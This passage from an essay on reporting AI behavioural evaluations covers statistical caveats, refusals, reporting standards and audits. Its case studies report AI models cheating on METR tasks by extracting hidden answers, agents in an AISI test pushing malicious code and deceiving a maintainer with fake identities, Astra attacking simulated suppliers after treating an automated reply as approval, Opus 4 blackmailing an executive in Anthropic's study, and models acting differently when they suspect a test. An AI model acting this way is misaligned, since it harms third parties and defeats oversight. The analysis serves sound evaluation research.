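Sometimes testers know what the model did but have no obvious way to score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to find its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, although METR wasn't trying to make it misbehave. By cheating, METR means exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

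| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

These treatments resemble the options for Model A's refusals, and discarding the cheating attempts has the same weakness as discarding refusals. It left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon. The interval rules out very little because its upper limit, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

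The choice of rule also determines Sol's rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts the 11.3-hour result roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, whereas the highest figure would put Sol far ahead. The true figure could also be below 11.3 hours, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success under every rule and makes all the estimates too high.

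METR doesn't consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concludes that Sol's abilities in software and research are not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It bases these conclusions on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A reader who distrusts the time horizon can still accept the conclusions if they find that other evidence convincing.

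The finding that the model cheated still holds even though its horizon is uncertain. How often it cheats is harder to generalise, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported attempted cheating by Sol in 12.6% of its cybersecurity tests, counting any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. That rate can't be compared with METR's, because the tasks and the definition of cheating are both different.

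METR's post also discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication. METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but it advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test in July. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

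The headline number counts actions, and a single run could contain several. The test consisted of 122 runs by seven models. AISI's figures break down as follows.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 (8%) | 19 |

Dividing 19 by 122 gives 16%, which isn't a useful rate. The overall rate of 8% isn't much more useful, because it depends on how many runs AISI happened to give each model. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is the most informative, with a Wilson interval from 11% to 35%. The other five models had about nine runs each, and a model with a clean record over nine runs could still have a true rate as high as 28%.

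Even the interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow, because the runs affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and instructions, which later agents found and used. AISI describes the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours, mainly from one agent's sustained activity. The nine runs may therefore be much closer to one incident and its after-effects than to nine separate decisions to break the rules.

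Several features of the test made such behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. OpenAI notes that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were out of scope, but gave no explicit rules for using the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond the task's intended scope.

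AISI doesn't think the faulty prompts explain every case of misbehavior, since some occurred in runs where agents had the instructions they needed. A breakdown of the ten runs by type of prompt would show how much the fault mattered. Until then, the 21% applies to an evaluation in which some tasks looked impossible, and a corrected version might produce a noticeably lower rate.

The result still shows that these agents can sustain a campaign of deception against real people without being told to deceive. AISI reads the numbers correctly when it calls the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new" and says it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere. Developers have enough evidence to decide whether to monitor their agents, but there is very little to show customers how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

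### Astra without its classifiers

AISI followed this with a test in a closed simulation, again with the cyber classifiers off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-5.5 never completed an unsanctioned attack on simulated software suppliers, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%.

Help Net Security doesn't report how many runs the percentages are based on. Both would fit 48 runs per model, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol, though other totals are possible. With 48 runs each, the Wilson intervals would be 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, which would be good evidence of a real difference in this test. With a third as many runs, the evidence would be much weaker.

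A second caveat is that Astra often asked for approval before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused, which could have lowered Astra's rate but not Sol's, because Sol never asked. The automated reply may therefore have widened the gap between them. Ambiguous instructions don't fully explain the attacks, because Astra still occasionally completed one after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope.

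OpenAI reports the opposite ranking from its own tests, in which Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings. Both results can be true because they cover different scenarios. Suppose that Astra misbehaves in 0.5% of ordinary tasks and Sol in 1% (both figures are invented), and that AISI's rates apply to security work. Astra would then misbehave more often overall only if security work made up more than about 2% of its tasks. Neither test supports a general claim that one model is better behaved than the other.

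AISI and OpenAI are both fairly careful about their caveats. AISI limits its summary to simulations and to a comparison with earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI expanded the limitations in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to state that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. That statement is general, but it stops readers from treating a test without failures as a guarantee.

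AISI also switched off the safeguards for a capability test reported in December. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network called Zero Energy in every completed run, while Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An infrastructure fault cut short another GPT-6 Astra run. Excluding that run hardly matters, because counting it as a failure would only lower the model's success rate from 100% to 92%.

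The other caveats matter more. The network had automated protection but no security team to respond, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The error weakens any claim that the models can get into such a network from outside. The finding that both Astra models are much more capable than Sol still holds if Sol had the same head start. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the network's design, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

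### Models that suspect a test

AISI considered simulation awareness the main limitation of its simulated test of Astra. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and acted differently as a result. AISI calls the broader problem evaluation awareness and regards it as a key issue for tests of alignment.

The best-known example is Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment, which gave 16 models access to email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of trials. Anthropic acknowledged that it had written the scenario to leave the model few other options and had placed the important facts unnaturally close together. It also knew of no such case in real deployments.

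In a separate version, Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. The model attempted blackmail in 55.1% of the trials where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded it was in a test. This suggests that suspecting a test makes the model behave better, so tests could understate the risk. But Anthropic didn't assign the beliefs at random. If the model was already inclined to blackmail, it may have been more likely to write that the situation was real, in which case the belief explains less of the gap than it appears to.

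If w is the share of trials in which the model believes that it is in a test, the reported rate is

w × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − w) × (rate when it doesn't)

Two models can therefore get different scores just because one is more suspicious. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. If two models had those levels of suspicion and both behaved like Opus 4 under each belief, the less suspicious one would score 47% and the other 34%. This calculation misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down, so Sol's lower rate could mean that it suspects tests less often or only that it mentions its suspicions less often.

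Awareness can also raise the rate, because a model that thinks nothing is real may see no harm in an attack it would otherwise avoid. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude gained access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. If Claude believed them, its behaviour is weak evidence that it would knowingly attack real targets, but strong evidence that a false belief of this kind can cause real damage. AISI is similarly unsure how far the agents in its July test thought they were in a fictional scenario.

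No limitations statement can fix this, but researchers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AISI has built a tool that simulates deployment settings for this purpose. Researchers can also report separate rates for trials in which the model said it suspected a test and trials in which it didn't. If the rates are similar, readers have somewhat less reason to worry. METR was reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and would worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

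### Worst cases on purpose

Many security researchers would reply that adversarial tests are meant to be unrepresentative, because attackers don't send average prompts. AISI says it uses permissive conditions for this reason, to show what a model can do in the hands of a capable human attacker. By this argument, complaining that a scenario is contrived or that the filters were off misses the purpose of the test.

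The argument is sound for claims about what can happen. If a model completes an attack without its classifiers, the developer knows that safety in that situation depends on those classifiers or other protections. The conditions are also less artificial than they look, because developers and testers often run models internally without the public safeguards. AISI's July test was a real case of agents causing trouble in that setting.

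A worst-case test doesn't measure how often something happens, but most readers will take 29.2% as a frequency. The result isn't a true upper limit either, because someone with more time or different methods may find a worse case. AISI notes that better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results for Zero Energy.

To estimate the risk with safeguards on, authors need to measure the safeguards separately. Suppose a classifier has a 95% chance of stopping any given attack. With one attempt per run, Astra's 29.2% would fall to about 1.5%. But if an agent keeps trying after each block and makes 20 attempts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets past the classifier, assuming its misses are independent. Authors therefore can't dismiss a bad result because the public version has safeguards, unless they have tested those safeguards against a persistent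 agent.

Rankings need particular care in worst-case tests. If testers spend a week finding prompts that work on Model A and then send the same prompts to Model B, A will probably look worse because they designed the attack for it. A fair comparison gives every model the same number of attempts and the same effort to adapt the attack. A team that only wants to find faults can ignore this if it doesn't publish the results as a ranking.

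### What belongs beside an attack success rate

Reports should give the number of attempts per goal, how they were combined, and the rate for a single attempt. If the main figure is a best-of-K rate, it should appear next to the result of repeating the plain request K times. For the invented evaluation, one sentence would be enough: B misbehaved in 40% of responses and, with four attempts per scenario, at least once in four of five scenarios.

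The authors should identify the judge and give its error rates for each model, with the number of responses that people checked. If the testers had to decide how to score cheating or other invalid attempts, they should give the result under each reasonable scoring rule, as METR did.

Limitations statements should also list which safeguards were on and which were off, the goals and permissions in the model's instructions, and any fault in the setup, with the number of affected runs. Readers who see only "some prompts were misconfigured" know to be cautious but can't recalculate a rate.

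Finally, researchers should keep every response and verdict, including those from failed attempts, and publish as much as they safely can. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the logs available from earlier work weren't detailed enough to recalculate the rates under a different rule.

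## What reporting standards ask for and what reports disclose

Several groups have published standards for reporting AI evaluations, and together these cover most of the details discussed so far. But the standards were designed mainly for tests of what a model can do, not tests of how often it misbehaves. The few audits of published reports suggest that evaluators often leave out basic figures.

### Four sets of advice

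In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They developed it with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it to write the model reports they publish alongside new models, and outsiders can use it to grade those reports. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a short card that summarises all of a model's evaluations.

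In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, which advises organisations that test other companies' models. Kaur offers a template for reporting a safety test that found no harmful output. Both are voluntary.

| | Sample size | Sampling settings | Refusals | Provider |
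|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM (summary checklist) | Number of test items and runs, with a measure of uncertainty | Exact model version and how testers elicited the answers | Which safety measures were active | No question |
| EvalCards | No field | Prompting method only | No field | No field |
| International Network | Several trials per item, the choice of number, and a measure of uncertainty | Temperature, top-p, top-k and reasoning effort, with reasons | Safeguards on or off, and a search of the logs for refusals | Name and any known serving details |
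| Kaur's template | Trials, events, responses per prompt, correlation and two upper bounds | No field | No field | No field |

The International Network comes closest to covering all four topics. It warns that different providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", and advises evaluators to check for a badly served model by comparing early results with published scores. This check is difficult in a small behavioural study because newly written scenarios have no published scores. Researchers could instead run a few dozen questions from a public benchmark on the same endpoint, though this would reveal only large faults.

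Refusals get the least attention. None of the four directly asks researchers to report how many requests the model refused or whether refusals count in the denominator. Disclosing that a filter was active doesn't show how many requests it stopped. In the invented evaluation, even if the researchers completed every field in Kaur's template about the number of trials and events, readers couldn't work out that A misbehaved in half of the responses it actually gave.

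### Drafts, conference rules and European law

The International Network bases much of its advice on AI 800-2, a NIST draft on automated benchmark tests. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are preliminary and voluntary, and the public could comment until 31 March 2026. The International Network was still citing the draft in July.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's suggestion that authors consider reporting results for each test item as well as the overall score. For a small study, that would mean a row for each scenario. The draft also treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers object that the draft presents repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repetition to be a basic requirement, and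 ran every task five times in their own study of 14 models. They have an interest in this, since much of their comment promotes reliability measures they developed in that study, but they are right that a single run can't show how consistent a behaviour is.

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes the classifiers that providers put around it. A developer could therefore follow the current templates fully without describing the filter that blocked a tester's requests. Amironesei and Dunietz explain that there is too little literature on documenting whole AI systems to base a standard on, and they invite suggestions for including such components.

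Academic conferences have more leverage because they can reject papers. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, has authors complete a checklist with questions on limitations, experimental details and error bars. The main conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) require a limitations section. These rules encourage authors to think about limitations, but a paper can meet them without reporting how many refusals there were or naming the provider.

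European requirements for model evaluations apply only to developers. Dhar and colleagues note that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. According to the International Network, the Code's appendix on model evaluations requires signatories to demonstrate the internal validity, external validity and reproducibility of their evaluations.

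The invented evaluation would be weak on internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the cause the researchers name produced the result, and here the provider could have produced it instead. External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and five scenarios are weak evidence of that. The study would also be hard to reproduce because B's reseller probably ignored a setting. But a university team that published the evaluation would have no obligations under the Code.

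### Using capability standards for behaviour

The International Network says its advice doesn't cover several kinds of work, including red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also leaves out how to build new tests and how to interpret results. Three of these exclusions apply to a typical small behavioural study, which measures a propensity with scenarios that its authors wrote and then draws a conclusion about safety.

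The exclusions are reasonable for a first document, and the International Network may address some of these areas later. Much of the advice on record-keeping still applies easily to behavioural studies, but two recommendations can cause problems there.

Adjusting prompts between runs to reduce refusals makes sense when researchers want to know the most a model can do, because a refusal hides its ability. In a test of harmful compliance, it changes the result. If the researchers had reworded scenarios 4 and 5 until A answered every request, A's rate could have risen from 30% to as much as 70%, and it would no longer have measured A's response to the original requests.

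As a rule of thumb, the International Network suggests using 70% to 80% of test items to tune the procedure and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result, though it notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentages. With five scenarios, this split leaves only one for the final result. Keeping the two sets separate is still sound practice, because researchers who keep adjusting a scenario until it produces the behaviour will overestimate how often the behaviour occurs. A small team could develop its prompts and scoring rule on two or three spare scenarios, then run the five it intends to report without further changes.

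STREAM has a narrower scope, covering benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities in which a model answers a fixed set of questions. McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would be fairly easy, but those are also capabilities rather than behaviours. Some of its criteria need rethinking for evaluations of behaviour. For example, reports should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability of concern. For a rare behaviour, 20 trials can show that a model does it but can't rule it out. STREAM also calls for a human baseline or an explanation of why one isn't suitable. Human scores help readers judge whether a model knows enough chemistry to be dangerous, but it's less clear whose rate of deception an AI sales agent should be compared with.

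Other parts of STREAM would help any behavioural study. It asks for an example test item with a response, the conditions that would prove the conclusions wrong, and any notable disagreements over interpretation. A single example would let readers see whether "deception" meant an outright lie or an omission. STREAM notes that it assesses only the quality of reporting, so a report of a poorly designed test could still get a high grade.

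### Kaur's template for a clean result

Kaur's template has 22 fields to complete for each model and each category of harm. Kaur claims that laboratories already have all the necessary data when they run an evaluation. That may be true of a large developer, but a small team can complete only about half the fields without more work.

Suppose the judge in the invented evaluation also checked B's 20 responses for threats against the user and found none.

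| Fields in the template | What the researchers could enter |
|---|---|
| Harm category and procedure | Threats against the user; five fixed scenarios |
| Trial unit, number of trials, events | Responses; 20; 0 |
| Responses per prompt | 4 |
| Correlation and effective sample size | At most 1; at least 5 |
| Exact upper bound (one-sided) | 13.9% |
| Upper bound adjusted for clustering | 45% |
| Smallest detectable effect and power | Possible only if they chose the effect in advance |
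| Evidence needed for a safety claim | A judgement about costs and prior odds |
| Success rates on unsafe and acceptable models | Unknown without reference models |
| Similarity to real prompts | Unknown without a sample of real use |
| Consistency under rewording and new attacks | Unknown without further runs |

The 45% figure is for the worst case, in which the 20 responses provide only as much information as five independent trials. It is discouraging, but more informative than "no threats were observed".

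The template also has a field for the strongest claim the test supports. Kaur's scale of claims starts with an upper bound on the harm rate, which a sample of any size can provide, and goes up to a hundredfold change in the odds that the model is unsafe. For behaviours with a rate of 1% or less, 20 responses support only the upper bound. Supporting even a twofold change in the odds would take at least 138 independent trials.

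The fields on reference models are the hardest for a small team to fill in. To measure how often the five scenarios draw out threats, the researchers need a model that is prone to making them. They could instruct an ordinary model to make threats, but this would only check that the judge recognises a threat, not that the scenarios can provoke one. Kaur admits that any reference model may be a poor stand-in for the model under test, and that the rate for acceptable models is even harder to estimate.

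Even researchers with more resources have difficulty making test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the comparison can't show whether the benchmarks resemble what attackers send.

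The template also omits details that could change the meaning of a clean result. It has no field for the judge, the temperature or the model version. If B had refused all 20 requests, the researchers could have entered the same counts and bounds. A team could fix this by adding a line each for the judge, the settings, the number of refusals and the endpoint.

### What audits have found

Kaur also reviewed nine public safety disclosures about frontier models. Only one harm rate in them had both an exact numerator and denominator, and none had the information on correlation needed to interpret it. The one rate with exact counts may be Claude 2's 4 in 328, since that model card is among the nine.

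This review is preliminary, and Kaur plans to publish the full audit separately. Kaur doesn't explain how the nine documents were chosen. The review also omits how many harm rates they contain, so readers can't calculate a percentage, and one out of ten would be much less alarming than one out of three hundred. It's still surprising that nine documents from a well-funded industry contained only one complete fraction.

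Dhar and colleagues reviewed 68 papers from 2018 to 2025 and grouped the problems they found under reproducibility, accessibility and accountability. One author assigned each paper to these groups, two others checked the work, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The review is a useful catalogue of problems, but it can't show how common they are, because it included only papers that discussed reporting problems, their consequences or ways to fix them.

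Their sample cards give more direct evidence on three models. The card for Qwen3-4B-Base lists no metric for 6 of its 11 capability scores and has no safety results. The card for another open model, OLMo 2, has a single safety score of 80.6, also without a metric, so a reader can't tell what was measured or even whether the score is a percentage. Three models are too few to represent the industry, though.

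*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) used a stricter method. Two outside coders searched system cards, benchmark papers and third-party reports for eight kinds of methodological detail. To measure typical practice, they assessed only the first capability score in each document's main text, even if the document described a later evaluation better. Fewer than 25% of documents of each type reported how the evaluators elicited the model's answers.

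That rule prevents coders from picking the best or worst example, but the first score in a system card may be a headline number with less explanation than the later safety tests. The coders also agreed poorly on two of the eight items, with agreement scores of 0.43 and 0.50 against a minimum of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance, so apparently even deciding whether a document contains a given detail can be hard.

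*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited claims about compressed models, which use less memory than the originals, and found that 5 of 16 eligible claims couldn't be assessed numerically from the published information. Only one of the other 11 seemed to rest on too small a sample. It had 1,838 test items where the audit called for 2,010, and it would have met the requirement under a slightly different assumption. Poor reporting was therefore a more common obstacle than small samples. The audit is itself small. If the 16 claims were a random sample, the Wilson interval for the share that can't be assessed would run from 14% to 56%.

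None of these audits sampled small behavioural studies. Most such studies cover only a few models and scenarios, so they have room to report more detail than a system card does, but nobody has yet counted how many do. A useful audit would record whether every behavioural evaluation published in a given period reports its refusals, its provider and its results by scenario.

### Are longer checklists worth the trouble?

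The usual objection to longer checklists is that they take time. Amironesei and Dunietz accept that documentation takes staff time and money and can delay a release, but add that good records can save work later. *Benchmark Contamination* attributes much of the missing detail in system cards to page limits, since one card may cover dozens of evaluations.

A small study has only one evaluation to describe, and most of the details are already in its logs. Developers of large models can put these details in a linked file. The International Network doesn't specify which of its recommendations evaluators should prioritise when resources are tight. A sensible rule is to report first what readers can't work out for themselves. Readers can calculate a confidence interval from 6 out of 20, but only the researchers know how many requests the model refused, which host served it and when. Even the researchers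 may be unable to recover these details if they don't record them during the run.

Authors can complete a checklist without telling readers anything useful. An evaluation card full of "N.A." technically counts as complete, and a report can give a temperature of 0 when the provider ignored the setting. Amironesei and Dunietz suggest that even superficial documentation might earn more trust than none, but that trust may be undeserved, so this is a weak defence of checklists.

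Asking for numbers makes it harder to give empty answers. An author who has written one vague sentence about refusals can answer "yes" when asked whether the paper discusses them, but a request for the number of refusals requires a figure that others can check against the logs. Even so, such requirements can't guarantee that a study can be repeated. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) treats the model version, configuration and date as prerequisites for replication, and recommends archiving the raw outputs because the same settings may produce different text.

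Better reporting may also not make results more reproducible in practice. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes an attempt to rerun published studies with a spending limit of $500. The researchers checked whether the original papers gave the model version, temperature, top-p and top-k, but they treated the benefit of such reporting to reproducibility as a hypothesis. Disclosure is still useful if nobody repeats a study, because readers need to know about A's eight refusals to interpret its 30%.

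Some details could also help people misuse a model. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators state whether the omissions matter to their conclusions. The paper also warns that a developer may press to have a near miss removed because nobody was hurt, even if it exposed a serious weakness. In one report, METR acknowledged leaving out some supporting context but didn't mark every omission.

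A small team may not be able to get a security institute to check its work, but it can still withhold dangerous prompts and publish the number of trials, the settings, the refusals and the provider's name. These details would rarely help an attacker. If a study found that one host's filters weren't working, however, the researchers could reasonably describe the fault and withhold the host's name until the company had fixed it.

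## Writing a caveat that qualifies the number

A report can disclose every setting, refusal and host without qualifying its headline result. Medical papers have the same problem. Puhan, Akl and colleagues (2012), in *Discussing study limitations in reports of biomedical studies*, cite a keyword search of 400 papers from leading medical journals. Only 17% used a word referring to limitations, and none discussed how a limitation could affect its conclusion. In another survey, two people read 300 papers and found that 73% acknowledged limitations, but few discussed what these meant for the findings.

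A caveat in a behavioural evaluation should let readers change something: the number, the range around it, or the sentence that contains it.

### Five parts

A usable caveat states a fact about the study, the claim it affects, the likely direction of the error, its size or a bound on its size, and what would resolve it. Medicine has similar lists. In *Limited by our limitations*, Ross and Bibler Zaidi (2019) ask authors to describe each limitation, explain its implications, suggest alternative approaches, and describe what they did to reduce the problem. STROBE, a medical reporting guideline quoted in *All That Glitters Isn't Gold*, asks for "both direction and magnitude of any potential bias".

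Ross and Bibler Zaidi give "small sample size" as an example of a generic limitation. The table shows how little such a statement would help a reader of the invented evaluation.

| Part | "Our sample size was limited" | A usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Small, but no number | 20 responses per model |
| Claim affected | None named | "B misbehaves more than A" |
| Direction | None | Either way |
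| Size | None | B's rate minus A's could be −18 to +36 points |
| What would resolve it | More data, but no amount | About 356 independent responses per model |

Authors leave out the direction of an error more often than any other part of a caveat, even when they could work it out. Puhan and colleagues give the example of a measurement that catches 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the rest. If these error rates are the same in both groups, a study will usually underestimate the difference between them. The same is true of a judge. By the earlier formula for judge error, the reported gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR, which here is 80% − 10%, or 70%, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 7. Authors can therefore often replace "the judge may have made errors" with "the judge's errors probably make the gap look smaller than it is". If the judge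 makes more mistakes on one model than on the other, the reported gap could be too large or too small, and the caveat should state that.

Sometimes researchers can't estimate the total error in a rate but can state how much each wrong verdict would change it. With 20 responses per model, for example, the change is 5 points. Readers can then decide how many wrong verdicts seem plausible.

### Published caveats with parts missing

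Okumura acknowledges that ten repeats of the same prompt aren't completely independent and that the statistical tests may not fully meet their assumptions. This caveat includes the fact and the claim it affects, but not the direction or size of the error. The direction is clear, because treating related responses as independent makes p-values too small when the claim is about scenarios in general.

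Okumura's p-values for the fall in caution between the academic and management framings are all below 10⁻²². If each of the six scenarios counts as one trial, the smallest two-sided p-value possible from a sign-flip test comparing the framings scenario by scenario is 2/64, or 0.031. That is above the 0.0125 that Okumura required after correcting for four tests. The fall in caution is still beyond reasonable doubt for the scenarios in which it occurred, but the evidence that it would occur in other scenarios is much weaker than Okumura's p-values suggest.

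A caveat can also fall short by giving the size of an error without applying it to a claim. Flathers and colleagues, who selected mental health conversations from a larger health benchmark, estimate that about 6% of the conversations they excluded were also relevant, by liberal standards. Their initial screen rejected 4,359 conversations, and 6% of those is about 260. They recovered 23, so roughly 240 may still be missing from their set of 610. Including those would raise mental health's share of the benchmark from the reported 12.2% to about 17%. Readers have to do this arithmetic themselves to learn that the reported share is probably too low.

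The same limitations section ends with the caveat that the comparison on 119 hard conversations "has wide intervals". In the paper's results table, the intervals for the leading models span about 0.09, roughly twice as much as on the full set, while the top two scores differ by only 0.007. One more clause in the caveat could have explained that the hard set can't identify a winner.

Termignon and colleagues list several differences in how the models on their French comparison site are served, and advise readers to consider them when interpreting the ranking. But they give the direction of the effect for only one, the site's early policy on system prompts, which may have disadvantaged open models. They don't estimate the size of any effect, so readers can't tell how far to adjust the ranking. The policy has since become more consistent, so the team could have shown roughly how much the early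 policy mattered by publishing a ranking based only on later votes.

Okumura also reassures readers that the problems don't undo the value of the work, as do Termignon and colleagues. *REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) cites a name for this habit of acknowledging a limitation only to play it down, the "dismissal". Such sentences add nothing a reader can use, and deleting them makes room for a number.

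### What a disclosure can do to a number

A caveat can widen the interval around a number, replace the number with a range, narrow the population the number describes, or withdraw a comparison. The right choice depends on where the error comes from.

| Source of the error | Would more responses of the same kind shrink it? | What the disclosure should do | In the invented evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
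| Chance | Yes | Widen the interval | A's 30% becomes 14.5% to 51.9% |
| Missing outcomes | No, but the error has known limits | Replace the number with a range | A's 30% becomes 30% to 70% |
| Trials that cover only some situations | No | Narrow the population | "A's rate" becomes "A's rate in these five scenarios" |
| Something besides the model that differs between the groups | No, and the limits are unknown | Withdraw the comparison | "B misbehaves more than A" goes |

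To choose a caveat, authors can imagine repeating the study thousands of times in exactly the same way and averaging the results. An error that would disappear is random, and an interval describes it well. If the error would remain, they should ask whether they know its limits. For example, a refused request either would or wouldn't have led to the behaviour, so the lowest and highest possible rates are known. If the limits are unknown but the rate is correct for a smaller set of cases, they can keep the number and say which cases it covers. If the claim is a comparison and an unknown error may affect one side more than the other, they have to drop the claim.

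The different services for A and B show why a wider interval can't deal with a confound. If 356 independent responses per model again gave 30% and 40%, the interval for the gap would shrink to about 3 to 17 points. That interval would exclude the true gap if B were really 5 points better than A, which the difference between the services could hide. The researchers could widen the interval to account for this only if they knew how much the services differ, which they don't. If they had good evidence that the services differ by no more than 5 points, they could replace the 10-point gap with a range of 5 to 15 points and then allow for chance.

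The opposite mistake is to withdraw a result that is merely imprecise. If chance were the only problem with the invented evaluation, the researchers should publish the interval of −18 to +36 points instead of calling the comparison inconclusive. From the interval, a buyer could see that B is unlikely to be 50 points worse than A, which might be all the buyer needs to know.

One number can need several of these changes. A's rate needs a range because of the refusals, a wider interval because of chance, and a narrower stated population because the evaluation used only five scenarios. The best first step is to identify any comparison that has to be removed, since calculating an interval for it would be wasted work.

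### Where to put it

Smith and colleagues interviewed or surveyed 30 researchers in machine learning and related fields while developing a tool for writing limitations sections. Several were unsure whether limitations belong in their own section or throughout the paper. Page limits forced them to choose which limitations to include. One participant's colleagues kept asking for a "Richter scale" to rank limitations by severity.

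When an evaluation reports a single rate, authors can measure a limitation by how far it could move that rate. In the invented evaluation, the provider confound could reverse the ranking. The refusals could raise A's rate by 40 points, leaving out one scenario could lower it by 17.5, and a wrong verdict would change it by 5. Limitations that could reverse or remove the main claim belong in the abstract, and those that could move the rate by only a point or two can go in the closing section.

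Puhan and colleagues recommend ending the results section of the abstract with one sentence on the one or two main limitations. They add that the abstract's conclusion should reflect how serious these are. Many people read only the abstract, so they will miss a caveat left to the body of the paper.

People also share tables without the text around them, so the best place for a denominator, a refusal count or the name of a service is the row it qualifies.

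| Model and service | Behaviour found | Refusals | 95% interval (independent responses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, maker's interface | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 | 14.5% to 51.9% |
| B, reseller | 8 of 20 (40%) | 0 | 21.9% to 61.3% |

Charts need more care because two bars side by side look like a ranking regardless of the text. Authors who have withdrawn a comparison should plot the models in separate panels or leave the chart out. If they keep it, they should name both services in the caption and state that the difference between the bars may not come from the models.

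The headline claim then has to agree with the caveat. Okumura's abstract reports p < .001 for all four models but doesn't mention that the trials weren't fully independent. It also reports that only 1 of 200 responses stayed cautious when the prompt asked for a recommendation or a justification. In the body of the paper, Okumura explains that this analysis is exploratory because the prompts were grouped based on the results. Someone reading only the abstract would take it for a planned test. *All That Glitters Isn't Gold* suggests that journals check whether authors temper their conclusions to reflect the limitations they acknowledge. Authors can check this themselves by reading the abstract alone and looking for anything the limitations section contradicts.

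### How readers respond

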